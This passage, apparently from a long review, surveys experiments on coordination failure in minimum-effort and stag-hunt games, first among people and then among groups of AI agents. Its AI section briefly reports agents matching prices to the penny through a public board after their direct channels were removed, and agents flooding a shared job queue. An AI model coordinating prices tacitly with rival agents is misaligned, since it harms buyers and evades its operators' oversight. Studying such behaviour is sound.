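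All these remedies start with a full-sized group. Weber started instead with two people, who usually coordinate well, and added others a few rounds later. He wanted to explain how large firms and communities could coordinate when large laboratory groups almost never did.

Each session had twelve participants and 22 rounds of the minimum-effort game. Every payoff was 40 cents lower than in the 1990 experiment, so a player who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 lost 30 cents. The first two people played as a pair for five or six rounds, and then the others joined, almost always one at a time. Everyone had a schedule showing when each person would join. In nine sessions, the people waiting to join sat in the room and saw the lowest effort in every round. In three others, they waited elsewhere and joined without knowing any earlier results. Five more groups began with all twelve members.

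| How the group began | Lowest effort in the first round with twelve members | Lowest effort in the fourth round with twelve members |
|---|---|---|
| Grew from two, newcomers knew the record | 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 5, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Grew from two, newcomers didn't know it | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Began with twelve | 4 or lower | 4, 1, 1, 1, 1 |

(Each number is one group, and each cell lists its groups from highest to lowest.)

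In three of the nine groups whose newcomers knew the record, the lowest effort never dropped below 7 as the group grew to twelve members. Weber counts five of the nine as at least partly successful, because their lowest effort was 3 or more for at least two rounds at full size. In all five groups that began with twelve members, the lowest effort eventually fell to 1. However, Weber had few groups of each kind, and the difference is significant only at the 10% level if each group counts as one observation.

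Growing slowly reduces the trust each step requires. Suppose eleven members already rely on each other to choose effort 7, and one person joins. Choosing 7 is then a good bet, as it is in a pair, if the newcomer is at least 50% likely to choose it. If ten people joined an established pair at once, each would have to be at least 93% likely to choose it.

A newcomer who has seen a run of 7s knows what the others expect, and the others know that the newcomer knows it. Without the record, newcomers made their first choice much as people in a new group do. In each of the three sessions without a record, at least six of the ten newcomers chose less than 7 in their first round. The groups in these sessions had dropped below 7 by the time they had four members and reached 1 by the time they had eight. They grew just as slowly as the groups with a record, so gradual growth did not help without the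 shared record.

Weber also analysed growth with a version of Crawford's model, in which players move towards the last outcome but random shocks keep scattering their choices. Informed newcomers adjust their first choice towards the group's last result, while uninformed ones don't, and their arrival makes everyone less certain. The model predicts that a group that grows with informed newcomers will tend to have higher effort than one that starts at full size. The model still allows effort to fall, and in four of the nine groups effort had fallen to 1 by the fourth round at full size.

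Adding members was risky even when the process was orderly. Across the twelve growing groups, the lowest effort dropped 34 times, and 24 of those drops came in a round when somebody joined. One group seemed to learn that the lowest effort fell by one whenever the group grew. Several members began lowering their choices in advance, so their shared expectations helped cause the decline.

In another experiment, Weber let a participant acting as manager decide how fast the group should grow. All four managers grew their groups too quickly, and effort fell. Two of them then started again and added people more slowly, ending with twelve members and lowest efforts of 6 and 7. This hints that a failed group might recover by shrinking to a size that can coordinate and then growing again. But there were only two cases, and Weber says his growth experiment offers no remedy for a group that is already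 large and stuck.

People may also form successful groups without a manager. In *Efficient Large‐Size Coordination Via Voluntary Group Formation*, players in a weakest-link game could leave their group or merge it with another, and larger groups had an economic advantage. Large groups with high effort came to dominate in most of the experimental communities. Members of small groups first got used to making maximum effort and trusted each other not to panic after an occasional dip, and people who had doubts at first joined in later. The result doesn't show that growth alone would have been enough, because the game rewarded larger size and let people leave partners they didn't trust.

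## Changing the payoffs, the commitments or the members

Messages, speeches and gradual growth mainly change what people expect of each other. A group can also change the payoff from effort, make choices harder to reverse or decide who takes part.

### A higher bonus for groups that are stuck

*A Change Would Do You Good* (Brandts and Cooper, 2004) tested whether money alone can help a group that is failing to coordinate. Groups of four employees played the weakest-link game with the bonus, in which each person chooses to work hard for 0 to 40 hours a week. The experimenters set the bonus rate, and nobody could send messages. The rate was 6 for the first ten rounds, and by the end of them the lowest effort was zero in 45 of the 58 groups.

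In 38 of these stuck groups, the rate then rose to 8, 10 or 14. Ten rounds later, all four employees were working 40 hours in 15 of the groups, the lowest effort was still zero in 11, and the other 12 had partly recovered. In groups where the rate stayed at 6, pausing and then announcing the same rate again briefly raised average effort from 9 hours to 16, but the lowest effort didn't change.

A larger raise should make the risk much more attractive. At a rate of 6, an employee needs 94% confidence in each of the other three to take it, compared with 85% at 8, 79% at 10 and 71% at 14. (Brandts and Cooper give 76% for a rate of 14, but their payoffs imply 71%.) Yet 8 of the 14 stuck groups with a raise to 8 or 10 recovered fully, but only 7 of the 24 with a raise to 14 did.

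Brandts and Cooper think the weak result at 14 is too consistent to be chance, and they speculate that people who were already earning well didn't bother to look for more. With so few groups, I would not read much into the gap on its own, but it fits the wider pattern, since nothing in the experiment suggests that a bigger raise leads to more recovery.

The raise seems to matter because it is common knowledge, so the whole group knows when to try again. In all 38 groups, at least one person responded by increasing their effort by 20 hours or more. Groups with more of these people tended to end up higher, although the link just misses significance at the 5% level. Cautious increases helped much less. Right after the raise, the lowest effort was still zero in 15 groups and had risen to 10 hours in 17. Ten rounds later, the groups that had been at zero averaged 22.7 hours, and those that had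 been at 10 averaged 19.4.

In a companion experiment, Brandts and Cooper found that groups recovered much less often after a raise when employees learned only the lowest effort in the group and so couldn't see anyone increase theirs. Delaying the raise also did some harm. In groups that spent twenty rounds at the low rate instead of ten, people tried just as hard at first but gave up sooner when the others were slow to follow.

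### Whether the improvement lasts

A firm gains little if it has to keep paying for the improvement, so Brandts and Cooper cut the bonus in some groups after ten rounds at 14. When they cut it to 10, the average lowest effort kept rising. When they cut it back to 6, four of the eight groups that had improved kept or regained their level, and the other four declined.

The difference was how people reacted to the first person who cut back. In two groups nobody cut back. In two others somebody did, but the colleagues who had held steady continued to do so, and the lowest effort recovered. In the four groups that declined, at least one more person cut back after the first.

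Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007) had less encouraging results with temporary incentives in *Solving coordination failure with "all-or-none" group-level incentives*. They let groups settle at the lowest effort in a minimum-effort game, then added a flat reward or penalty that depended on what the whole group achieved. Both worked while in force, even when the sums were tiny, but groups tended to fall back once the incentives ended. The large groups in the 1990 experiment also collapsed within five rounds when effort was no longer free.

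Group size may partly explain the different results. After one person lapses, a group of four recovers if the other three hold steady, while a group of fifteen needs the other fourteen to. But none of these experiments varied both group size and whether the incentive was removed, so this is a conjecture.

### Cheaper effort

Lowering the cost of effort makes coordination more likely, much as raising the reward does. Goeree and Holt tested this with new groups, so their results are about preventing coordination failure. Each player chose any effort from 110 to 170 and earned one cent per unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus a charge for each unit of their own effort.

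In pairs that changed every round, the charge for a unit of effort was either 25% or 75% of what a unit of the pair's minimum effort earned. First choices were about the same at both charges. In the last three of the ten rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low charge and 126 at the high one. Sessions with the same charge still differed a good deal, with one high-charge session ending at 112 and another at 135.

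Groups of three played with charges of 10% and 50%. The potential function puts the threshold for three players at one third, so it predicts high effort at 10% and low effort at 50%. As predicted, effort rose to the top of the range at 10% and fell at 50%. A third player therefore does not prevent high effort when the charge for effort is low enough, though this rests on one session at each charge.

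Myung and Romero (2013), in *Comparative Statics of the Minimum-Effort Coordination Game*, also found that effort fell as its cost rose. Average earnings mostly fell too, but not steadily. This may be partly because groups settled faster when effort was expensive, and people who give up early waste less effort.

### Competition between groups

Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002), in *The effect of intergroup competition on group coordination*, had pairs of seven-player teams compete for ten rounds. Each team played the minimum-effort game with the 1990 payoffs, counted in points. Under those payoffs, each player earns 130 if everyone chooses effort 7, while a player who chooses effort 1 earns 70 whatever the others do. The team with the higher minimum earned its usual payoffs and the other team got nothing. In a tie, every player got half the usual payoff.

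Average effort began at about 5.6 with or without competition. By the last round it was 5.3 in the competing teams and about 2.5 in teams that played separately. Some of the separate teams could see how the other team was doing, but this made no difference, so comparison changed what people did only when it affected their pay. Every member chose 7 in the last round in 3 of the 12 competing teams and in none of the 18 separate teams.

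Competition of this kind takes away the safe choice, because a team whose lowest effort is 1 can at best tie, for 35 points each. Members of a losing team also have nothing to lose by raising their effort, since they are already earning nothing. The lowest effort rose after 51% of losses, compared with 20% of the times a separate team saw that it had done worse than the other team.

This improvement from winner-take-all competition helps whoever benefits from the effort, but not the players making it. If one team wins, its members earn at most 130 points each and the losers earn nothing. If both teams reach effort 7, everyone earns 65. The average across the two teams therefore can't exceed 65 points, which is less than the 70 that each player could have guaranteed without competition.

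Bornstein and colleagues also tried a milder version that kept the safe choice. Everyone earned the usual payoffs, and each member of the winning team got an extra 100 pesetas, or 50 in a tie. Average effort ended at 4.0, higher than in the separate teams but only at the 6% significance level, and the lowest effort wasn't significantly higher. They conclude that the milder version works too, but with only five pairs of teams, the evidence is much weaker. They also expect group size to matter more when the safe choice remains, but leave that to later research.

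### Promises that gradually become binding

Blume and Ortmann's players could announce 7 and then choose a different number, because they made their real choice after the messages. In *A Road to Efficiency through Communication and Commitment*, Avoyan and Ramos (2023) let players in a minimum-effort game gradually commit to the choices they announce while they are still communicating. In theory, this makes the best outcome the only one that rational players will reach.

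Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014) study a general version of the idea. Before a deadline, each player prepares an action and gets chances to revise it at random moments. When time runs out, each player plays the action they prepared last.

To see why this can remove strategic uncertainty, suppose that fifteen people choose between efforts 1 and 7 with the 1990 payoffs. Everyone can see what the others have posted, and each person gets a chance to revise about every five seconds. The reasoning runs backwards from the deadline:

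1. If everyone has posted 7, nobody changes it, because 1.30 is the most anyone can earn.
2. If one person is still at 1, that person switches to 7 at the next chance, however late it comes. The other fourteen choices are in plain view, and nobody has a reason to leave 7 once the last person joins.
3. If two people are still at 1 and one of them gets a chance, switching pays off as long as the other also gets one before the deadline. With three and a half seconds left, the odds of that are slightly better than even, which is all that effort 7 requires.
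4. If three people are still at 1, the first to get a chance can count on the other two in the same way, given a little more time. The argument continues back to a group in which all fifteen have posted 1.

If the countdown is long enough, even the first person to move can therefore expect the others to follow, because each will gain by following. The remaining risk is that someone never gets a turn, and the group can make that as unlikely as it wants by lengthening the countdown.

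Ordinary messages don't give the reasoning a secure starting point. Even if all fifteen players post 7, they make their real choices later, simultaneously and in private, so each must still trust the other fourteen. Binding also weakens Aumann's objection, because a player who posts 7 while secretly planning to choose 4 may never get another chance to switch.

The argument relies on the strong assumption that people reason back through many steps, or at least expect others to act as if they had. In the laboratory, Avoyan and Ramos found that their mechanism raised earnings significantly and led to more efficient play than several kinds of non-binding talk.

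A weaker form of commitment relies on people's wish to keep their word. Before players exchanged messages, Jacquemet, Luchini and colleagues asked them to sign a voluntary oath to tell the truth (*Coordination with Communication under Oath*, 2015). Coordination rose by nearly 50%. Senders became more truthful, and receivers trusted them more.

### Showing a choice instead of promising one

Part of the benefit of posted choices may come from seeing them. *Perfect and imperfect real-time monitoring in a minimum-effort game* (Deck and Nikiforakis, 2012) reports that almost all groups reached the best equilibrium when players could watch everyone's choices in real time. When players sat in a circle and could watch only their immediate neighbours, they did no better than players without a live view. This result is worrying for large groups, where watching everyone is hardest.

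Letting members see each other's choices can also help a group recover from coordination failure. In *Overcoming Coordination Failure in a Critical Mass Game*, Masiliūnas (2017) studied a game in which success requires enough players to take part, though not necessarily all. Players first chose an action and could then pay to show it to the others. Half the groups escaped coordination failure when showing was cheap, but none did when it was expensive. A high price presumably discourages people from leading by example.

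### Choosing whom to play with

In *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016) let people in groups of 8 and 24 choose their partners. Two people interacted only if both agreed to, and each person's reward depended on the lowest effort among themselves and their partners. Groups of both sizes reached the highest effort and earned 40% to 60% more than groups that could not choose partners.

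They did it through exclusion, with people who made a high effort dropping those who made a low one in the early rounds. The people left out then raised their own effort. Effort 1 is no longer safe when the others can respond by leaving. Dropping a careless partner also reduces the number of people who can spoil a player's result, which seemed to be what mattered in the experiments on loops and links.

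This is encouraging for large groups, since 24 people is twice as many as in Weber's grown groups. But exclusion requires players to know who is holding them back and to be able to manage without that person. If each member does a part of the job nobody else can do, excluding one stops the work.

In *Team production benefits from a permanent fear of exclusion* (2018), Kopányi-Peuker, Offerman and Sloof let a manager replace members of a weakest-link team at a cost. A lasting threat of replacement raised effort.

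### Paying for a place

Auctioning places in a group lets people select themselves into it. In *Asset Markets as an Equilibrium Selection Mechanism* (1993), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had eighteen people bid for nine places in the median game. The price rose until buyers could earn it back only if they reached the best equilibrium, which they then did.

In that game, each player earns 1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and 1.20 if everyone chooses 6. Someone who pays 1.25 for a place and expects the group to settle at 6 would expect to lose 5 cents, so paying that price suggests that a buyer expects 7. Every buyer also knows that the other eight have paid it. The auction also excludes the less confident half of the bidders.

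The signal is only part of the explanation. Cachon and Camerer found in 1996 that coordination also improved when everyone had to pay a fee, even though players can't infer each other's plans from a compulsory payment. People seem to avoid choices that are sure to lose them money, and to expect others to do the same.

The auction has two drawbacks as a remedy. At a price of 1.25, the buyers coordinate perfectly but keep only 5 cents each, and the seller takes the rest. Its success under the lenient median rule is also much weaker evidence that it would work on tasks that need everyone.

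### The remedies compared

The group sizes below are the largest in which experimenters have tested each remedy, and a remedy may also work in larger groups. Agranov, in *Communication in Games*, knows of no research that explicitly tests how the number of players changes the effect of communication. In a related field study of farmers' cooperatives in Senegal, revealing how much members intended to sell led to more joint selling, particularly in larger groups, according to *Cheap Talk and Coordination in the Lab and in the Field*.

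| Remedy | What it changes | Largest group tested | Prevention or recovery | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from everyone | expectations | 9 | prevention | messages before every round |
| Advice that everyone hears | expectations | 8 | prevention | finding good advice |
| A leader's speech | expectations | failed in large groups | early recovery | very little |
| A manager's messages | expectations | 4 | recovery | a manager who writes well |
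| Gradual growth | expectations | 12 | prevention | time, and many attempts fail |
| A higher bonus | payoffs | 4 | recovery | the bonus, at least for a while |
| All-or-none rewards or penalties | payoffs | small groups | recovery | payments that may have to continue |
| Cheaper effort | payoffs | 14 to 16, with free effort | both | somebody else bears the cost |
| Competition | payoffs | 7 per team | prevention | the losers' pay, or a prize |
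| Choices that gradually bind | commitments | small groups | prevention | freedom to change one's mind late |
| Choices that others can see | information | small groups | both | showing and watching them |
| Choosing partners | members | 24 | prevention | some people are left out at first |
| Threat of replacement | members | small groups | prevention | replacements, and a lasting threat |
| Auctioned places | members | 9, under the median rule | prevention | most of the gain goes to the seller |

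## Does the human result carry over to AI agents?

The laboratory results apply to a large group of AI agents only if five claims about the agents hold:

1. They face choices between a safe option and a better one that pays off only if other agents choose it too.
2. One agent that holds back spoils the result for the others.
3. Each agent chooses without knowing what the others will do.
4. Their choices vary independently, as people's mostly do, so a larger group is more likely to contain a cautious member.
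5. A bad outcome sets a precedent that the agents then follow.

Each claim is true of some deployments but not others. The claim that agents choose independently is the most doubtful, because a developer can run a thousand copies of the same model.

### Do agents face this kind of choice?

Suppose a hundred companies each use an AI agent to exchange orders with the other ninety-nine. Each agent can keep using the old order format, which is worth 3 to its company whatever the others do, or switch to a shared protocol, which is worth 10 if all hundred agents switch and nothing otherwise. All the companies want everyone to switch, and none gains from another's failure. This is a stag hunt with a hundred hunters. By the global-games rule, a group this large would switch only if the protocol were worth more than 300 to each company.

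Real choices are often less stark. An agent might support both formats for a while, so that switching risks almost nothing. Agents that all work for one developer may also have nothing to save by holding back. In the 1990 experiment, most people chose effort 7 as soon as effort was free, and an agent whose only goal is the team's result is in a similar position. (Some risk can remain even then. If fifty agents are converting a program to a new design and a half-converted program won't run, each has a reason to leave its part alone unless it expects the rest to convert theirs.)

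Many agents don't make strategic choices. Anthropic reports that agents work together efficiently when they can use each other as tools, sending a clear request and getting back a clear result, but struggle when they have to treat each other as long-lived peers with separate goals. The human result is therefore most relevant to peer teams, which have no agent in charge, and to agents with different owners. It is unclear how often either group faces a real stag hunt.

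### Can one agent spoil the result?

In some large projects, no single agent matters much. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and discuss their findings on a shared forum. The agents running Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. An agent that missed a flaw didn't affect the others' findings. Coordination was much harder when agents had to build on each other's code, as in Anthropic's game-building swarms.

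Even when agents depend on each other, a developer can often replace one that has stalled or give its task to another. Shared protocols are also usually useful even if some companies don't adopt them. Suppose the payoff from the new protocol were 10 multiplied by the share of other companies using it. A company would gain by switching if more than 30% of the others switched. If it considered every share equally likely, it would expect a payoff of 5 and switch, whether there were a hundred companies or a million.

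The human result should carry over best to tasks where one failure ruins the outcome for everyone, such as changing a database format when a single program still writing the old format would corrupt the shared data.

### Do agents have to guess what others will do?

Agents in a shared workspace can easily read each other's messages and files before they act. They may also be able to coordinate without messages. In a pricing game, Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods they all bought at the same wholesale price, each trying to maximise its own profit. After Anthropic removed every direct channel between them, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public listings board.

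That board showed players what the others had done, and the game gave them many rounds to respond. A hundred companies that have to choose a protocol by the same deadline don't have this advantage. Their agents could exchange promises, but an agent dealing with strangers usually has no reputation to lose by breaking one. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but says the forum's success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how inclined the model is to collaborate.

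### Are the agents' choices independent?

In a group of people, it is reasonable to assume that somebody will be unusually cautious. The assumption is weaker for copies of one model. Suppose that all the agents act alike with probability *r* and otherwise choose independently, and that each agent takes the risk with probability *p* in either case. The probability that all *n* agents take the risk is then

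*rp* + (1 − *r*)*p*^*n*

The first term covers the cases in which one shared choice decides for everybody, and it doesn't depend on the number of agents. The second is the familiar product of separate choices, which shrinks quickly as the group grows. For a hundred companies whose agents each switch to the protocol with probability 0.9, the results are:

| Chance that all act alike (*r*) | All 100 switch | None switches | Average payoff per company |
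|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.003% | practically never | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 27% | 3% | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 5% | 4.80 |
| 0.8 | 72% | 8% | 7.50 |
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 9.30 |

If the agents choose independently, about ninety of them switch and get nothing, when each company could have got 3 by keeping the old format. At *r* = 0.8 they do much better, and group size matters far less. Two agents would both switch 88% of the time, and a hundred would all switch 72% of the time.

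If the agents lean against switching, their similarity makes it more likely that none of them switch. If each switches with probability 0.1 and *r* is still 0.8, all hundred keep the old format 72% of the time.

Agents having the same odds of switching isn't enough to raise *r*. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. A hundred copies may each have a 90% chance of switching, but if they choose independently, *r* is zero and they almost never all switch. For *r* to be high, something the agents share has to determine the choice for all of them at once, such as a strong tendency in the model that the prompt triggers every time.

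### How alike agents are

Anthropic gives several examples of agents making the same choice from a huge range of options. When 30 agents running the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". Agents who were free to write about anything repeatedly called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a group asked to build something impressive, over half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although the agents in this group could have talked to each other and divided up the ideas, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

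Twelve of the 30 agents in the first example chose a different branch name, so a task that needed all 30 to match would still have failed. Anthropic also expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different companies' models.

Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, measured likeness more systematically. They asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. One version set no further goal, one rewarded matching another participant's answer, and one rewarded giving a different answer. Two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer this often:

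| Pair | No goal | Goal: match | Goal: differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The models named the number 1 in about 6% of cases when they had no goal, but in 79% when the goal was to match, so they weren't just repeating their favourite answers. The number 1 is a focal point here, and models seem to find focal points more easily than people do.

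The 72% is the rate at which two copies match, not a value for *r*. If two copies match 72% of the time on some question, the most common answer has a probability of at most 85%. A hundred copies answering independently would then all give that answer less than once in ten million tries. Copies can therefore agree often in pairs and still almost always fail at a task that needs everyone. Developers can raise agreement by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Ballestero and colleagues found that this helped copies match but made them worse at giving different answers.

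Models from different companies also often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so better models may not bring more variety.

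Open-ended questions leave more room for disagreement. *Can LLMs Coordinate?* describes an informal test in which five models from different companies tried to match each other on 75 prompts. All five answered 7 when asked for a number between 1 and 10, and all five called a minor lake a "pond". But on average, even the best model, GPT-5, matched only 1.84 of the other four.

Sharing a rule doesn't help if the agents apply it to different inputs. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models questions from earlier experiments with people and shuffled the order of the answers. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then picked the first answer on the list, which could change with each shuffle. More reasoning didn't improve matching. Models from the same family matched better than models from different families. The models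 also missed some focal points that were obvious to people. When asked to choose the same prize, people overwhelmingly chose money, while the models most often chose chocolate.

These are mostly tests of matching, with no safe option, so they may be weak evidence of how similarly agents would act in a stag hunt.

### Do agents expect the others to be like them?

The formula treats *p* as fixed, but an agent's willingness to take a risk should depend on what it expects the others to do. Suppose an agent treats the other 99 as separate players who will each switch with probability 0.9. It should conclude that the chance of all of them switching is only 0.003%, and should keep the old format. If every agent reasons this way, none will switch, no matter how similar they are.

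An agent that knows about the likeness can treat its own inclination as evidence of what the others will do. If it leans towards switching, the probability that all the others do too is *r* + (1 − *r*)*p*^(*n* − 1), which is about 80% when *r* is 0.8. The protocol requires only 30%, so switching is a good bet. This is an ordinary inference from a sample of one, so likeness supports the risky choice in a stag hunt without any unusual theory of rationality.

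In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, the same observation supports cooperation only under evidential decision theory, a more controversial view that recommends whichever choice would be the best news about what the others will do. In *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation*, Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) report that some agents reason roughly like this. Their agents reached stable cooperation in simple social dilemmas, apparently because each inferred that a similar partner would decide as it did.

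Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* by giving nine models a score for how similar the other player's decision-making was to theirs. In a one-round prisoner's dilemma, six of the nine went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%. In a two-player stag hunt, models already tended to cooperate by hunting stag, so the scores mattered mainly when they were low and made models less likely to do so.

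The effect weakened with a third player. In a game where three players could each pay into a common fund, only one of the five models Kundu and colleagues tested still cooperated at high rates once similarity reached 60%. The researchers point out that if each of the other two players has a separate 50% chance of deciding the same way, both will only 25% of the time. With 99 others, even 95% similarity to each gives only a 0.6% chance that all of them decide alike. Similarity holds up as the group grows if it comes from a single shared source rather than many separate resemblances.

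Agents may also misjudge how similar they are. On very difficult exam questions, the models that Kundu and colleagues compared often gave different answers, yet rated each other as highly similar after reading each other's reasoning. Some even cooperated more when the similarity score supposedly came from random coin tosses. In a stag hunt that needs everyone, agents that overestimate their similarity would take the risk when the expected payoff doesn't justify it. Other evidence suggests that models make little use of real similarity. When Ballestero and colleagues told a model that the other player was an exact copy, agreement improved by only about two percentage points.

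### When likeness does harm

Being alike hurts agents when they need to do different things. When Ballestero and colleagues asked copies of a model to give different answers, the copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time. Limited ability doesn't fully explain this, because the rate fell to 12% when the researchers had each model write a long list of answers and pick one at random. *Crowded at the Frontier* (Chong, Khor and Ismady, 2026) reports that in an experiment by Sinishaw and colleagues, models that knew they were facing copies of themselves did well in games where the players wanted the same outcome, but several did worse than the equilibrium benchmark in games that rewarded different choices.

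The flooded job queue at Anthropic shows how damaging this can be, since every agent chose to repeat its requests as fast as it could. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied a smaller version, in which three or four agents repeatedly decided whether to use a resource that could serve only one or two of them. Larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and smaller ones in 53.8%. Agents choosing at random with suitable odds would overload it in about 26% to 31% of rounds, depending on the set-up. The comparison between model sizes is uncertain because other conditions also varied, but both sizes did worse than random choice would. Mori and Johnson attribute this to agents reasoning alike about the same history and therefore making the same choices.

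Chong and colleagues had 11 agents repeatedly choose between two sides, with those on the less crowded side winning each round, and varied how many agents ran the stronger of two models. A single agent with the stronger model had a small and uncertain advantage. When six agents used it, they did worse than the other five, as if they were crowding onto the same side. The researchers also gave each agent a private random number that it could have used to break the pattern, but the agents rarely followed it and the advantage didn't return.

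Similarity between models also reduces the benefit of asking many of them for a second opinion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote among 15 models on legal questions. The majority was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When several models were wrong, on average 87% of them chose the same wrong answer.

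A similar loss can occur in a stag hunt that needs only a majority to take the risk. If 101 players each take the risk with probability 0.6, the group has a 98% chance of success when they choose independently, but only 60% when they always act alike. Similarity therefore helps when success needs everyone, but it can hurt when the threshold is low enough for differences between players to cancel out.

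### Do bad outcomes become precedents?

People in a failed group remember what happened, while an agent may start its next task with no memory of the last one. In Anthropic's words, agents have "no colleague who remembers them". Losing that memory removes good precedents as well as bad ones. In Weber's growing groups, newcomers who didn't know the group's history lowered effort even when the existing members had done well.

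Many agents do inherit a record, through logs, shared files or long conversations. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports that remembering more past rounds tends to reduce cooperation among language models, though the effect varies with the model and the game. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, always cooperated in a prisoner's dilemma when it answered without written reasoning, whether it saw 0 or 80 earlier rounds. The games were social dilemmas, so the results are only indirect evidence about precedent in a stag hunt.

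Unlike experimenters with human participants, developers can restart a stuck group of agents with a blank memory or give it the record of a group that succeeded. A blank restart would remove the precedent but not the doubts that led to it, so the group could fail again in the same way.

### Where size should matter

The table below gives the predictions that follow from the theory and the evidence so far. Running groups of 2, 15 and 100 copies of an agent at several temperatures could test them. If independent variation causes the failures, a lower temperature should improve results in tasks that need everyone, provided the agents tend to choose the risky option, and worsen them in congestion tasks.

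| Interaction | Effect of more agents if they choose independently | Effect of agents acting alike |
|---|---|---|
| A risk that needs every agent | sharply lowers the chance of success | removes most of the size effect, but all may play safe together |
| A risk that needs a fixed share of agents | little harm, and a benefit if enough agents already lean towards the risk | makes success depend on one shared choice |
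| A convention, such as a data format | makes it harder for everyone to match | makes matching easier |
| Congestion, such as a job queue with fixed capacity | hurts once demand exceeds capacity | makes overload worse |
| A search for separate finds, such as software flaws | helps | reduces the benefit, because agents duplicate work |
| A vote on the right answer | helps if each agent is usually right | removes much of the benefit |
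| A one-round social dilemma | little change, because defecting pays at any size | helps if agents treat their own choice as evidence about the others; otherwise all defect together |
| Tasks that a lead agent assigns | more bookkeeping, but little doubt about others | repeats the same mistake across many tasks |

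## How AI agents play games with a safe and a risky choice

Language models have played several of the games in which large groups of people tend to fail to coordinate. The models mostly choose the risky option, even where theory favours the safe one. The reason is less clear, but it matters because agents that succeed out of habit could fail once their partners or payoffs change.

### Minimum effort with ten agents

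In the broadest test, Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, compared 41 open-weight models, meaning models that anyone can download. The smallest had 0.6 billion parameters and the largest 70 billion. Ten copies of a model played the minimum-effort game for five rounds, and the researchers repeated this 50 times for each model. In every round, each agent saw a summary of the earlier rounds and chose an effort from 0 to 10. The payoff was

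payoff = 2 × (lowest effort among all ten) − (own effort)

Each agent earns twice the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. The 1990 experiment used the same two-to-one ratio. If all ten agents choose 10, each earns 10. An agent that chooses 0 always earns 0, while one that chooses 10 loses 10 if any other agent chooses 0.

The models came within 20% of the best outcome in 64% of cases. But in a game about a shared resource, where taking more always benefits the individual, they did so in fewer than 1% of cases.

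Kumar and colleagues write that people playing the minimum-effort game converge on an average effort of about 3 to 4, citing the 1990 experiment and Devetag and Ortmann's survey. That estimate is too high for groups of ten. In human groups of nine and of 14 to 16, final-round effort averaged between 1 and 2 when converted to a scale from 0 to 10. The gap between people and models therefore looks wider than the paper suggests, although the models' figures are averages over all five rounds.

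Average effort can also be high when coordination fails. If eight agents choose 10 and two choose 0, the average is 8, but each of the eight loses 10.

Some of the small models chose efforts of 9.9 to 10 in the minimum-effort game, but they chose large numbers in other games too. In one game, the group needed about 1.25 units from each agent per round, and these models gave 8.7 to 9.8. Their high effort is therefore weak evidence that they understood the coordination problem. Several larger models, which adapted much better to the different games, averaged efforts of 6.1 to 9.5 in the minimum-effort game.

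The prompt may also have helped. In it, the researchers named the game and told the agents that everyone would do best if all chose 10, but that this required trust. A second version left out the statement about the best outcome but still described the group as only as strong as its weakest link. The change in wording made no reliable difference, but the researchers report this only for their six games combined.

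An earlier benchmark, *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025), gave a similar result for models released between 2022 and 2024. In the minimum-effort game, the models consistently made choices that led to high payoffs and scored much better than people. The paper doesn't give the payoffs or the number of players, so we can't tell how demanding this version was.

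Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models did well because their choices varied less than people's. Their results from another game, the battle of the sexes, support this. In that game, two players want to match but prefer different equilibria, so the fairest arrangement is to take turns. Most models failed to do this, since a steady choice helps when everyone should keep doing the same thing but not when players need to alternate.

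The consistency of AI agents' choices could explain much of the difference between them and people. A large group of people tends to include someone who starts with a low choice, which leads the others to lower theirs. If copies of a model hardly vary, adding more of them doesn't have this effect.

### A stag hunt that needs all ten

In *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks*, Ilami and Heydari (2026) had ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, play a stag hunt for 20 rounds. An agent that hunted stag earned 20 if all ten did so and nothing otherwise, while an agent that hunted hare always earned 12. The agents couldn't send messages, but after each round they learned whether the hunt had succeeded and how many agents had hunted hare. The prompt named the game and told them that everyone would earn far more by coordinating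 on stag.

The researchers tested whether it mattered what agents could see by adding observation links, each of which let one agent see another's past choices. Ten agents can have up to 90 links. The researchers ran each condition 12 times and scored it by adding up the group's payoffs, with each round counting 5% less than the one before. A group that always hunted stag would score 2,566, and one that always hunted hare would score 1,540.

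| Observation links | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2,082 |
| 25 | 1,857 |
| 40, in four different layouts | 2,428 to 2,536 |
| 70 | 2,411 |
| All 90 | 2,408 |

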